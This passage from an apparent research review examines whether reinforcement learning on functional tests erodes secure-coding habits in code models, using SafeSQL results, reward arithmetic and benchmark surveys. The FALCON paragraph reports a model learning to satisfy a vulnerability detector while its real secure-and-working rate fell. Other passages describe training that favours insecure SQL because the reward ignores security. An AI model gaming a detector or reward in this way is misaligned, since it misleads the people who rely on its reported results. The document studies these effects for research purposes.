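On the two security sets, the formula correctly predicts whether the secure rate rises or falls in four of six cases. Guessing "down" every time would have been right in all six. The predicted size of the change is close for the 7B model on SecCodePLT+ but far off on SafeSQL. The prediction is worst for the 7B model on SafeSQL. Its secure programs passed more often than its insecure ones, so the formula predicted a slight rise in the secure rate, but the rate fell by 82 points.

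Two weaknesses in the data could excuse a wrong direction. The untrained 7B model wrote only 10 insecure programs on SafeSQL, of which 5 passed, so the 50% could easily have been 70%. The other weakness is pooling. The formula holds for one task at a time, but the published rates combine 85 tasks. An invented pair of tasks shows why this matters:

| | Secure programs that pass | Insecure programs that pass |
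|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 72 of 90 (80%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Hard task | 1 of 10 (10%) | 18 of 90 (20%) |
| Both together | 73 of 100 (73%) | 27 of 100 (27%) |

Insecure programs do better than secure ones on each task, so training should lower the secure rate on both. Secure programs still do much better in the pooled figures, because the model mostly writes secure code on the easy task. Something similar could have happened in SafeSQL if the 7B model wrote parameterised queries for simple requests and pasted values into the query text for complicated ones.

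Neither weakness can explain why the results depart from the idealised equation, because the joint rate of working, secure programs also fell on SafeSQL. A program that passes every test earns the highest possible reward. Under the idealised equation, its probability grows in proportion to that reward minus the average, which is never negative. So the probability of writing a working, secure program can't fall on any task or in the pooled figures. The partial credit and the penalty for crashing don't change this, since they apply only to programs that fail something. The joint rate rose at every model size on SecCodePLT+, but on SafeSQL it fell at every size, from 20.0% to 2.4%, from 27.1% to 5.9% and from 58.8% to 3.5%.

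The argument assumes that the model behaves similarly on the training tasks and the test tasks, which were different. This is a fair assumption for SafeSQL because all its tasks are variations on the same seed programs. The remaining possible explanations are a habit that spread across tasks, an accident of the training runs, or a measurement error, none of which is accounted for by selection among individual programs.

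### Why did SafeSQL collapse?

The most likely explanation seems to be that the model learned a way of writing queries on some tasks and applied it to the rest. Almost every SafeSQL task requires choosing whether to pass values as parameters or paste them into the query, so what the model learns on one task can carry over to all the others. Training would then favor the style with the higher average reward, and that style could replace the other even on tasks where the other had produced working programs.

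It's not obvious that pasting earned more, given that secure programs passed more often. But the reward was not simply a pass or a fail. A program that ran and returned the wrong rows earned at least 0, while one that crashed earned −1, and parameterised queries offer an extra way to crash:

```python
query = "SELECT name FROM rooms WHERE type = ? AND price < ?"
conn.execute(query, (room_type,))
```

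The query has two placeholders but receives one value, so Python's database library raises an error. A query with its values pasted in can't fail this way because it has no separate list of values. Suppose, using invented figures, that 67% of secure programs pass, 25% crash and 8% return wrong rows, while 50% of insecure programs pass, 5% crash and 45% return wrong rows. If a pass earns 1, a crash earns −1 and wrong rows earn 0, ignoring partial credit, the average rewards are 0.42 for secure programs and 0.45 for insecure ones. The insecure style then earns more despite passing less often. The real percentages would show whether this happened.

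The 7B model's odds of writing a secure program fell by a factor of 120, from 75:10 before training to 5:80 afterwards. At the theoretical optimum for a drift penalty of 0.001, this shift would require insecure programs to earn an average reward only about 0.005 higher than secure ones. Actual training stops short of the optimum, so it would need a larger difference in reward to shift the odds that far.

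Nearly every task that test-only training solved could also be solved with secure code. When Yao and colleagues added the detector's verdict to the reward, the trained models passed the functional tests on just one task fewer at each size than models trained on tests alone, and the 3B and 7B models reached a secure rate of 100%. In one 0.5B run that the researchers followed through training, the programs actually switched from pasted values to parameterised queries. Training on tests alone led models away from such secure solutions, even though they would have earned almost the same reward.

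The paper gives only one result per setting, so the collapse could be an accident of training. If drift had no preferred direction, the expected vulnerability rate of the 7B model would have stayed at its starting level of 11.8%, and the chance of ending at 94.1% or more would be at most 11.8 divided by 94.1, or 12.5%. The same calculation gives upper limits of 59% for the 3B model and 48% for the 0.5B model. If the three runs were also independent, the chance of all three collapses would be below 4%. Rad and colleagues describe drift that favours whichever style is more common at the start, which makes the 7B result even harder to explain, since most of that model's programs were initially secure. The three models started at secure rates of 88%, 46% and 54% but all ended below 10%, which suggests a common cause in the tasks or the reward.

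Measurement error could account for part of the fall. Consider a search with an optional price limit:

```python
query = "SELECT name FROM rooms WHERE type = ?"
values = [room_type]
if max_price is not None:
    query += " AND price <= ?"
    values.append(max_price)
conn.execute(query, values)
```

This code is safe because user input enters the query only as a value. A cautious detector might still flag it because it assembles the query in pieces. If test-only training made such code more common, the detector would report more vulnerabilities that weren't real. But to explain the whole collapse, nearly all of the 7B model's programs would have to be safe code wrongly flagged for this reason, which is hard to believe.

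Fairly cheap data could separate these explanations:

- Sixteen or more programs per task from the untrained model, each with its exact reward and its style of query, would show whether pasting earned more on the same task.
- Saved copies of the model from different points in training would show whether the insecure style spread to tasks that the model had already solved securely.
- Five repeat runs from the same starting model would measure drift directly.
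- Injection attacks on the final programs would check the detector. SafeSQL already has safety tests for every task, and Yao and colleagues used them as a training reward in another experiment.

A further experiment could exclude one kind of query from training, such as table updates, and measure whether the model still writes those queries in the insecure style. This would help show whether the model learned the style as a general habit or as a template for familiar tasks.

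### A quality that barely moved

Training on tests with PPO doesn't always cause this collapse. In APPS+, the untested quality is whether a program is clean, meaning that MyPy, a type checker for Python, finds no problems such as a missing annotation or an attempt to divide text by a number. Python ignores annotations when it runs a program, so leaving one out can't make a test fail. Test-only training hardly changed the share of clean programs, which went from 14.1% to 14.6% at 3B and from 15.8% to 15.0% at 7B. Among working programs, the clean share went from 19.7% to 20.3% at 3B and from 18.3% to 18.2% at 7B. These results closely match the idealised prediction.

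The 0.5B model's results were less consistent. Its clean share fell from 21.8% to 17.3% overall but rose from 25.5% to 30.0% among working programs.

Type checking may have survived when parameterised queries didn't partly because the model learned less on APPS+. At 7B, the functional rate rose by 8 points on APPS+, compared with 22 on SafeSQL and 48 on SecCodePLT+. More learning means more updates that can change habits the tests don't check. But the amount of learning can't be the full explanation, because security fell much less on SecCodePLT+ than on SafeSQL despite the larger functional gain.

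The variety of the tasks probably matters more. Every SafeSQL task involves the same security decision, whereas SecCodePLT+ tasks cover 17 CWE types. A habit that makes database queries less safe need not affect how the model checks permissions or handles web addresses. The ablation reports no breakdown by CWE type, so the SecCodePLT+ total could also hide improvements in some types and declines in others.

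APPS+ is a lenient comparison in one respect, since most of the programs already had type errors or missing annotations before training, which left less room for the results to get worse. A fall as large as SafeSQL's would still have been obvious, because 15% of 519 programs is about 80.

### How far the result carries

All the models come from one family and have at most 7 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems. They also write code without reasoning first, so the ablation can't show whether a model that reasons would notice that its query is open to injection before settling on a coding style.

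The training tasks also resemble the test tasks unusually closely. After training, the 0.5B model passed 73% of SecCodePLT+ tasks, while the untrained 7B model passed 30%. The smaller model is unlikely to have become better at programming in general than the larger one, so much of its gain probably came from learning what these tests require, such as how to format a return value or handle an error. Training also repeated the same tasks many times. If a batch held 256 tasks, one pass over SafeSQL's 339 training tasks took little more than one update.

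A developer training a commercial model would use far more varied problems, few of which involve a database. Most tasks wouldn't reward or penalise an insecure query style, so selection for it would be less consistent. But the training run would also be much longer, giving a small advantage more time to accumulate. SafeSQL therefore shows that test-only RL can destroy a secure habit in a model that already has it, but it doesn't give a sensible estimate of how often that happens in ordinary training.

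### Other experiments

Much of the other research on secure code generation trains a model with a security reward and compares it with the same model before that training. It doesn't include the comparison needed here, with a model given the same training without the security reward.

An ablation by Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, comes closer. Their framework, SecCoderX, uses a second model to detect whether generated code is vulnerable. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with GRPO, once with the full reward and once without the vulnerability reward, and tested both versions on CyberSecEval and CWEval. The untrained model had an average secure rate of 47.6% and an average functionality score of 57.3%. Training without the vulnerability reward raised these to 48.1% and 59.7%. With the full reward, the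 secure rate was 54.0% and the functionality score was 56.3%.

At first sight this shows that reinforcement learning for functionality leaves security alone. But SecCoderX has no functional tests in its reward. It stands in for them by comparing each program with the one that the model wrote before training, in length and in the structure of the code. The structural comparison enters the reward only when it is multiplied by the vulnerability verdict:

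$$r = r_{\text{fmt}} + r_{\text{vul}} + r_{\text{len}} + r_{\text{vul}} \cdot r_{\text{len}}(1 + r_{\text{ast}})$$

Here r_fmt rewards the correct output format, r_vul secure code, r_len a length close to the original, and r_ast a similar structure. If r_vul is zero throughout, the last term disappears, including the structural comparison. The remaining terms reward only correct formatting and a program about as long as the original, so they are unlikely to change security much. The ablation therefore provides little evidence about rewards for passing tests. It is more useful as a control for the training procedure, since it suggests that running GRPO on security-sensitive tasks doesn't by itself erode security.

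*Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with "vanilla PPO", a baseline that its appendix describes as trained on security rewards for whole programs. The baseline therefore shows the effect of a coarser security reward, not of training on tests alone. Vanilla PPO lowered the joint rate on CWEval's C and C++ tasks from 28.9% to 26.9%. The paper attributes this decline to the absence of explicit safety constraints, which could be misread as meaning that the model was trained for functionality alone. On two other benchmarks, which don't check whether the code works, vanilla PPO raised the secure rate.

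Neither *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) nor *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes a model trained on functional tests alone. *PurpCode* first fine-tuned a model on examples of reasoning about security rules, then applied reinforcement learning to a mixture of tasks, some rewarding correct code and others rewarding secure code or proper handling of malicious requests. The researchers left reinforcement learning without fine-tuning out of their comparison because a preliminary attempt failed when the starting model couldn't produce good enough reasoning about safety. Even that attempt would have included the security rewards. *AuraForge* used no reinforcement learning. It fine-tuned a small coding agent on a stronger model's attempts, keeping only those that passed both functional and security tests. A second agent, fine-tuned on attempts selected by functional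 tests alone, would have shown how much the security filter contributed.

*Towards Secure and Explainable Smart Contract Generation* (2025) suggests that the missing result can't be reliably estimated by training with less and less weight on security and extrapolating to zero. The experiment trained a model to write smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, and varied the weights of the different parts of the reward. With a weight of 0.7 on security, 15.28% of the contracts were vulnerable, compared with 8.60% under a more balanced reward. Because more weight on security can lead to more vulnerable code, a trend among mixed rewards is a poor guide to what happens without a security reward.

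*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) describes the experiment best placed to supply a better test-only arm. Its system, FALCON, attacks generated programs and checks from their behaviour whether the attack succeeded. The researchers trained the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with GRPO under six security rewards, with three runs of each, and measured the joint rate on held-out tasks. One of the rewards came from REAL's detector. At 3B, that reward kept rising while the joint rate eventually declined, so a model can learn to satisfy the detector without writing better code. The result casts some doubt on the scores that REAL reports for models trained against its detector, but it doesn't affect the test-only arm in the same way, because those models weren't rewarded for satisfying the detector.

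All six versions of the training use the same formula, in which λ sets the weight of security:

$$r = (1 - \lambda)\, r_{\text{func}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{sec}}$$

The researchers fixed λ at 0.5. Setting it to 0 would let the same training code run RL on tests alone. That experiment would also need repeat runs to measure random variation, and a security measure that doesn't depend on REAL's detector.

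## Do reasoning models write safer code than base and instruction-tuned models?

Released reasoning models were trained for much longer than the small models in REAL's experiment, so they might show what coding rewards do at full scale. They score somewhat better than other models on most security benchmarks, but developers usually change several things between one model and the next, and any of these changes could explain a better score.

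### Base and instruction-tuned models

*Secure-Instruct* (Li, Rabbi and colleagues, 2025) measured the security of code from four small pretrained models before and after instruction tuning. Each model was tuned on 15,600 programs written by larger language models, covering 44 CWE types. Two static analysers had found no vulnerability in any of the programs. Because the examples were chosen for security, the study does not directly test the effect of tuning on ordinary requests and answers.

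CWEBench, a benchmark the researchers assembled, uses the static analyser CodeQL and gives a secure rate. A second benchmark, CWEval, gives a joint rate. The table also includes each pretrained model's score on HumanEval, a standard test of short Python functions. All figures are percentages.

| Model | HumanEval before tuning | Secure rate, CWEBench | Joint rate, CWEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 25.5 | 47.6 → 69.8 | 8.9 → 22.9 |
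| Mistral-7B | 23.0 | 51.5 → 66.4 | 12.5 → 18.3 |
| CodeGen2-7B | 15.3 | 48.8 → 57.0 | 7.4 → 7.5 |
| StarCoder-1B | 11.7 | 55.4 → 67.5 | 6.1 → 7.4 |

Every rate rose, but the experiment can't separate the effect of learning to follow requests from the effect of seeing thousands of secure programs. Li and colleagues also tested SafeCoder, an earlier set of models that other researchers had tuned on real vulnerability fixes and ordinary coding examples. SafeCoder's version of CodeLlama-7B scored 32.0% on HumanEval, up from 25.5%, while its joint rate on CWEval fell from 8.9% to 7.1%. The drop is about two of the benchmark's 119 tasks, so it may be noise, but the model became clearly better at coding without producing more code that was both working and secure.

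Patir and colleagues describe a "Qwen2.5 base run" on CWEval that produced similar shares of working and secure programs, working but vulnerable programs, and broken programs. Their study compares methods for making models write safer code, so "base" may mean the model before any of those methods rather than before instruction tuning. The effect of ordinary instruction tuning on security therefore remains largely unmeasured.

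### Why weak models can look safe

Before tuning, StarCoder-1B was the weakest of the four models at coding but had the highest secure rate on CWEBench, while CodeLlama-7B was the strongest and had the lowest rate. StarCoder-1B ranked last on CWEval, which requires programs to work as well as be secure.

The same effect probably contributed to a well-known 2023 result. Bhatt and colleagues ran CyberSecEval on seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families and found that the more advanced models suggested insecure code more often. CyberSecEval runs no functional tests, so a weak model can score well with incomplete code. A model that is better at continuing existing code is also more likely to reproduce the insecure original.

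*The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026) reported a similar ranking from the security consultancy IOActive, which tested 27 models and coding applications on 730 prompts that never mentioned security. Automated detectors gave each program 2 points if it was secure, 1 if its protection was incomplete and 0 if it was vulnerable. The older open model StarCoder2 scored 62.8% of the available points, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 59.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 55.9%. IOActive ran no functional tests either, so models may have ranked higher by writing simple or incomplete code.

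Reasoning models had no visible advantage in this study. OpenAI's o3, o1 and o3-mini scored 58.2%, 55.7% and 54.4%, while its older models GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o scored 57.9%, 57.2% and 56.6%. These differences are too small to rank the models reliably, because when IOActive ran 20 models five times each, a model's highest and lowest scores differed by 6.65 points on average. The software around a model mattered far more. GPT-5.4 scored 78.7% inside OpenAI's Codex application, 19 points higher than on its own.

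Other recent studies don't support the idea that better models write less secure code. *TOSSS* (Damie, Makhanu et al., 2026) showed 14 models real functions before and after a security fix and asked which version they preferred, without mentioning security. On C and C++ code, the older Llama 3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the fixed version 72% and 75% of the time, while GLM-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 chose it 86% to 88% of the time.

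Choosing secure code is easier than writing it, and a fix often adds a visible check, so a model that simply picks the longer code could also do well. But Patir and colleagues found a similar pattern in code that models wrote. Across ten models, those with more knowledge of secure coding also produced more code that was both working and secure on CWEval (rank correlation 0.71), though general ability could account for both the knowledge and the better code.

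### Reasoning models and their closest relatives

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 come from the same base model, but only R1 writes out long reasoning before it answers. Vero and colleagues tested both on BaxBench and reported how often each of 13 CWE types occurred. Without security instructions, R1's rate was lower for ten types, equal for two and higher for one. They also tried prompts with a general security reminder and prompts that named the relevant weaknesses. The next table gives the simple average over the 13 types.

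| Prompt | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 31% | 19% |
| General security reminder | 29% | 13% |
| Relevant weaknesses named | 18% | 6% |

The general reminder also affected R1 more than V3. One type of vulnerability occurred in 83% of R1's programs without the reminder and 33% with it, while V3's rate rose from 84% to 86%. R1 could apparently avoid this flaw but often didn't unless the prompt mentioned security.

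These rates seem to cover only working programs. The smallest model in the comparison has no rate for one weakness, as would happen if it had produced no working programs for that weakness. If the rates do exclude broken code, then broken code that happens to resist attacks doesn't explain R1's advantage. But the two models may have solved different tasks, which could explain part of it.

The comparison between R1 and V3 shows that one complete training recipe produced safer code than another, but it doesn't isolate the effect of RL that rewards only passing tests. R1's training had four stages and included learned judgements of safety. DeepSeek also used some RL on V3, rewarding it for passing tests on some coding problems, and trained it on reasoning samples from an early R1 model.

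Two models built on Qwen2.5-32B allow another useful comparison. Alibaba trained the reasoning model QwQ-32B using reinforcement learning that included rewards for passing coding tests. DeepSeek trained its model to imitate R1's answers (distillation), without applying reinforcement learning to it. *SecPI* (2026), which trains reasoning models to consider security, reports results for QwQ-32B and for "Qwen 32B-D", which appears from its name to be DeepSeek's distilled model. The figures below come from a setting labelled "Generic Secure", so they don't show how the models behave without security guidance. The last row comes from *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), which tested DeepSeek's newer reasoning model V4-Pro at its maximum reasoning effort.

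| Model and benchmark | Functional rate | Joint rate | Conditional secure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, CWEval | 82% | 54.1% | 66.1% |
| Qwen 32B-D, CWEval | 67% | 41.8% | 62.6% |
| QwQ-32B, BaxBench | 28% | 18.1% | 64.2% |
| Qwen 32B-D, BaxBench | 23% | 16.1% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, *Last Secure Code Benchmark* | 74% | 18% | 24% |

For the two Qwen models, the functional rates follow from the other columns, on the assumption that *SecPI*'s "SecRatio" is the conditional secure rate.

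QwQ-32B produced more code that was both working and secure on CWEval and BaxBench. On CWEval, about four-fifths of its advantage came from writing more working programs. Its conditional secure rate was slightly higher on CWEval and slightly lower on BaxBench, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance. These results match the selection formula's prediction for when safeguards don't affect test results. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B tested under the same conditions would be a better comparison, because both models here were trained to reason.

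Of the 450 programs V4-Pro generated, 331 worked, but only 81 of those were also secure. Its conditional secure rate can't be compared directly with the Qwen models' rates because the benchmarks contain different tasks and attacks.

A study funded by Checkmarx, a company that sells application security tools, found a similar gap in other recent models. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report gave 200 tasks to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models produced working code for 83% to 95% of the tasks, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. For 24% to 36% of the tasks, the code both worked and avoided the flaw that the task was designed to elicit. At most 43% of any model's working code was therefore free of that flaw.

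### Veracode's series

Veracode, an American company, has run the same kind of test on successive generations of models since 2025. It sells tools for finding vulnerabilities, so evidence that AI-generated code is unsafe helps its business. Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) describes 80 tasks in Java, JavaScript, C# and Python, with five tasks for each combination of language and weakness. The four weaknesses are:

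- SQL injection (CWE-89)
- cross-site scripting (CWE-80), in which text from an attacker runs as a script in another visitor's browser
- log injection (CWE-117), in which an attacker uses characters such as line breaks to forge entries in a program's log
- weak cryptography (CWE-327)

For each task, Veracode removed part of a function and inserted a comment describing what the missing code should do. The model filled the gap without any instructions about security, and Veracode's static analyser checked the result. Veracode didn't test whether the code worked, so its published "security pass rate" is the share of compiling programs that passed the security check, whether or not they did the task. Veracode checked a small subset by hand and found it extremely rare for code to be secure only because it failed to do the task.

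The average was 55% in the first report, in July 2025, and Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) gave almost the same figure. The October 2026 results by weakness come from *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026), an independent analysis of Veracode's announcement. Dashes mark figures missing from the accounts used here.

| Security pass rate | July 2025 | October 2025 | Summer 2026 | October 2026 |
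|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 55% | – | 56% | 62% |
| Best model | – | 72% | 68% | 73% |
| Weak cryptography | – | above 85% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | – | – | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 14% | below 14% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | about 12% | 12% | 12.6% |

In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol shared first place at 73%. A year earlier, Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini. Each of the 80 tasks is worth 1.25 points, so if Veracode used the same tasks throughout, the new leaders beat GPT-5 Mini by at most one task. Veracode (2026) called 73% a record that broke "the previous high of 68%", but that was GPT-5.5's score, the best of summer 2026, and Veracode's own summer report mentions GPT-5 Mini's 72%.

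The rise in the average is harder to interpret because the headline and the breakdowns probably cover different models. Each of the four weaknesses has 20 tasks, so when nearly all the code compiles, a model's overall score should equal the average of its four weakness scores. Vonk noticed that October's 18 model scores do average 62%, but the four weakness rates average only 50.4% and the four language rates 52.9%. In the summer report, the 11 new models average 56.3%, which is the published headline, but the weakness rates average 49.3%. The breakdowns must therefore include other models, presumably those from earlier rounds.

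This could hide most of the recent progress. If about 170 models came before October's 18 models, the changes in both breakdowns imply that the new models averaged about 62%, which matches the headline figure. They would then have passed roughly 43% of the cross-site scripting tasks but only 14% of the log injection tasks. The figure of 170 is an inference, because Veracode says only that it has tested more than 100 models. With 120 earlier models, the cross-site scripting estimate would be 36%, still far above the published 18%.

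### Veracode's reasoning gap

Reasoning models averaged 56% in the summer 2026 report, compared with 51% for the rest. Veracode suggests that reasoning acts like an internal code review, catching insecure code before the model gives its answer. However, these averages cover the full dataset, which goes back to 2023. Reasoning models arrived only in late 2024, so the other group contains all the oldest models. The gap is also small, between four and five of the 80 tasks.

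Scores vary much more among recent models than between the two groups. All or nearly all of the 11 models from summer 2026 can reason before answering, yet their scores ranged from 50% to 68%, with six at 53% or below. eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* lists GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 in joint second place at 62%. Coding models averaged 51% and general-purpose models 52%, so training for code made little difference on average.

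The strongest evidence in the series that reasoning makes code safer comes from OpenAI's GPT-5 family. In October 2025, GPT-5 Mini scored 72% and GPT-5 scored 70%, while GPT-5-chat, which doesn't reason, scored 52%. The gap of 18 to 20 points amounts to about 15 tasks, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

GPT-5 Mini, the reasoning model, was probably much better than GPT-5-chat at making text safe before putting it in a web page or a log, which the cross-site scripting and log injection tasks test. If both models passed 85% of the SQL and cryptography tasks, which is about the average, then GPT-5 Mini passed 59% of the remaining tasks and GPT-5-chat passed 19%. Even if GPT-5 Mini passed every SQL and cryptography task, it needed to pass 44% of the remaining tasks to reach 72% overall.

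Veracode attributes most models' poor results on these tasks to an "architectural limitation". A model given only a single function can't determine whether a variable contains text from a user and therefore needs cleaning. GPT-5 Mini's score shows that models can overcome this limit. A programmer who doesn't know where text came from can clean it anyway, and so can a model. Cleaning text regardless of its source may also explain the recent progress on cross-site scripting, where web frameworks offer a standard way to display text safely. According to Vonk, Chris Wysopal of Veracode has cautioned that the improvement doesn't yet prove that models can follow user input through a program.

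OpenAI's result also doesn't extend to reasoning models in general. In the same round, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 59%, Grok 4 scored 55% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 50%. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025), a system for generating security benchmarks, classifies all three as reasoning models. Some models can answer with or without reasoning, so their scores may depend on the setting Veracode used.

### Why these gaps don't isolate reinforcement learning

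Release date is the most obvious difference between the groups. *AutoBaxBuilder* lists GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among its reasoning models, and GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 7B among the others. The reasoning models are mostly newer, and newer models have usually been trained on more recent code. Veracode thinks SQL injection became less common partly because programmers increasingly use parameterised queries, which therefore appear more often in training data. A model could learn to use them in pretraining, before any reinforcement learning.

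The groups also differ in model size, but this probably explains little of Veracode's gap. Models with more than 100 billion parameters averaged 53% in the summer report, and those with fewer than 20 billion averaged 51%. GPT-5 Mini scored slightly higher than the larger GPT-5.

The label "reasoning model" describes how a model answers and doesn't reliably indicate whether it was rewarded for passing tests. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model reasons at length although it had no reinforcement learning of its own, while DeepSeek-V3 was trained with some coding rewards but answers directly. The label itself can also be uncertain, since *AutoBaxBuilder* counts Qwen3 Coder 480B as a reasoning model although Alibaba released it without a thinking mode.

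Developers may also train models specifically for security without disclosing it. Veracode suspects that OpenAI, which published GPT-5's results on hacking challenges, did this, and suggests that OpenAI's reasoning training may have included examples of secure code. This is a guess, but if it is right, GPT-5's advantage is weak evidence about the effect of rewards that only check whether code works.

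Comparing successive models from one company avoids some of these problems. On Veracode's test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 53% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 50%, while Opus 4 scored 50% and Opus 4.1 scored 49%. The newer models presumably had more reinforcement learning on code, but they didn't score higher. The declines amount to only one to three tasks, which is too few to be evidence of harm. Comparing the same model with thinking on and off holds training fixed, so it measures the effect of thinking rather than of the rewards.

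A better test is already possible with two public models. In 2025, the Agentica project and Together AI released DeepCoder-14B, which they made by training DeepSeek's distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 24,000 coding problems, rewarding a program only if it passed its tests. Both the original model and DeepCoder reason before answering. Running them on CWEval, with many programs per task and prompts that don't mention security, would give all four rates before and after large-scale training with test-based rewards.

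## Is the difference due to training or to thinking before answering?

A reasoning model could write safer code for two reasons. Training may have changed the code it writes by default, so that it uses a parameterised query even without reasoning first. Or its defaults may be the same as before, and reasoning before it answers gives it a chance to notice that a search box accepts untrusted input. Average vulnerability rates across different models can't separate these explanations.

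If the difference is due to thinking before answering, test-only RL could make code safer by teaching a model to reason at length, even if the tests never reward a safeguard. The gain should then disappear when the model answers immediately, and a model without this training might gain as much from extra reasoning steps.

### The same model with thinking on and off

Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A.S.E*, tested 26 models on whole repositories and ran some of them with thinking both on and off, which holds training fixed. They took 40 open-source web projects with a documented vulnerability, removed the vulnerable code, and asked each model to write the missing code from a description of what it should do and related files from the project. They created another 80 tasks by renaming variables and restructuring the code.

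Each model submitted a patch, a list of line changes that a tool applies to the project. The quality score is the share of patches that apply cleanly and pass basic checks, such as correct syntax. The security score is the share of all attempts that reduce the number of alerts from static analysis rules written for the vulnerability being tested. A patch that doesn't apply counts as insecure, so dividing the security score by the quality score gives the secure share of usable patches. The table shows each score as a percentage, first without thinking and then with it.

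| Model | Quality | Security | Security ÷ quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 91.58 → 89.85 | 46.72 → 44.65 | 51.0 → 49.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92.37 → 76.81 | 34.78 → 34.10 | 37.7 → 44.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 85.82 → 79.84 | 31.95 → 30.70 | 37.2 → 38.5 |

Lian and colleagues conclude that slow thinking can make security worse, and that a larger reasoning budget does not necessarily produce better code. The scores support the second conclusion better than the first. Thinking lowered the security score by at most about two points, and for Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 the whole decline came from patches that failed the quality checks. In one SQL injection task, Sonnet 4 with thinking wrote a parameterised query but attached it to the wrong lines, so the patch failed. The share of Sonnet 4's usable patches that were secure rose by almost seven points with thinking, though this could easily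 be chance because the 120 tasks come from only 40 projects.

The benchmark has no functional tests, and its scores depend heavily on whether a model can write a valid patch, which OpenAI's o3 did in 0.36% of attempts. Lian and colleagues also compared only thinking with no thinking, so their results don't show how a larger thinking budget would affect a model that already reasons.

The difference was bigger between the "Instruct" and "Thinking" versions of Qwen3, but Alibaba released these as separate models, so their training differs too. At 235 billion parameters, the thinking version scored 46.89% on quality and 24.51% on security, while the instruct version scored 82.08% and 48.03%. The share of usable patches that were secure was 52% for the thinking version and 59% for the instruct version. At 4 billion parameters, the thinking version had the higher share, at 76% against 65%.

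*Compared to What?* (Shaw, 2026) added a third condition. Shaw gave Claude Opus 4.6 100 requests for infrastructure code, which tells a cloud provider what servers, storage and access rules to create. The model either answered directly, was told to reason step by step, or used Anthropic's built-in extended thinking. Three static analysers counted security problems per resource. The instruction to reason made almost no difference (−1.3%), but extended thinking produced 12.0% fewer problems per resource than the instruction did.

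This suggests that trained thinking helps in a way that a request to think does not, at least on the 60 simple tasks, whose averages match the percentages. On the 40 complex tasks, requested reasoning had the lowest average, at 1.90 problems per resource, compared with 4.06 for extended thinking and 4.38 for direct answers. The medians were almost identical, at 0.65, 0.65 and 0.68, so a few files with very many problems probably account for the gap in the averages.

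Extended thinking also used less than 1% of the output tokens, which leaves little room for a careful security review. When thinking is on, Anthropic's interface requires a higher temperature, a setting that makes answers more random, so Shaw couldn't separate the effects of thinking and temperature. Of the 100 requests, 52 asked for something insecure, such as an open port for remote login, so fewer problems could sometimes mean that the model ignored the request.

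### Extra steps without extra training

*SCGAgent* (Saul, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a script could replace trained reasoning. The model first writes a draft and a set of unit tests. It then predicts which CWE types might affect the draft, and the script looks up guidelines the researchers wrote for those types. One guideline is to convert text to numbers with C's `strtol` rather than `atoi`, which handles errors badly. The model applies the relevant guidelines one at a time and reruns its tests after each change. If a test fails, the model decides whether the code or the test is wrong and corrects it.

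The researchers generated five programs for each of the 31 C tasks in CWEval. The security reminder was one sentence asking for secure code without vulnerabilities. All figures are percentages.

| Model and set-up | Functional rate | Joint rate | Conditional secure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 87.1 | 60.6 | 69.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, security reminder | 87.1 | 61.9 | 71.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, workflow | 85.2 | 75.5 | 88.6 |
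| o4-mini | 89.0 | 67.1 | 75.4 |
| o4-mini, security reminder | 88.4 | 74.8 | 84.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.3 | 53.5 | 65.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3, security reminder | 82.6 | 60.6 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.9 | 61.3 | 74.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, security reminder | 84.5 | 69.0 | 81.7 |

Sonnet 3.7, used without long reasoning, had a joint rate of 61% at first, compared with 67% for the reasoning model o4-mini. The workflow raised Sonnet's rate to 76%, about the same as o4-mini's 75% after a reminder. The workflow didn't change Sonnet's parameters, so Sonnet could already write the safer programs when something prompted it to. So at least part of a reasoning model's advantage seems to come from using such abilities more often, which doesn't require better coding habits.

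The DeepSeek results support the same conclusion. V3 with a one-sentence security reminder almost matched R1 without one, on both the joint rate and the conditional secure rate. The reminder helped both models about equally on these tasks, but on BaxBench it had helped R1 much more than V3.

But the workflow gives the model information as well as time. In a separate set of runs, Saul and colleagues found that descriptions of the predicted CWE types didn't help Sonnet, whose joint rate was 59.1% with them and 60.6% with no guidance. The guidelines raised the joint rate to 69.9% but lowered the functional rate from 87.1% to 80.6%. Testing and repair then recovered most of the lost functionality. So the improvement depended on concrete advice from security experts, which a reasoning model has to recall by itself.

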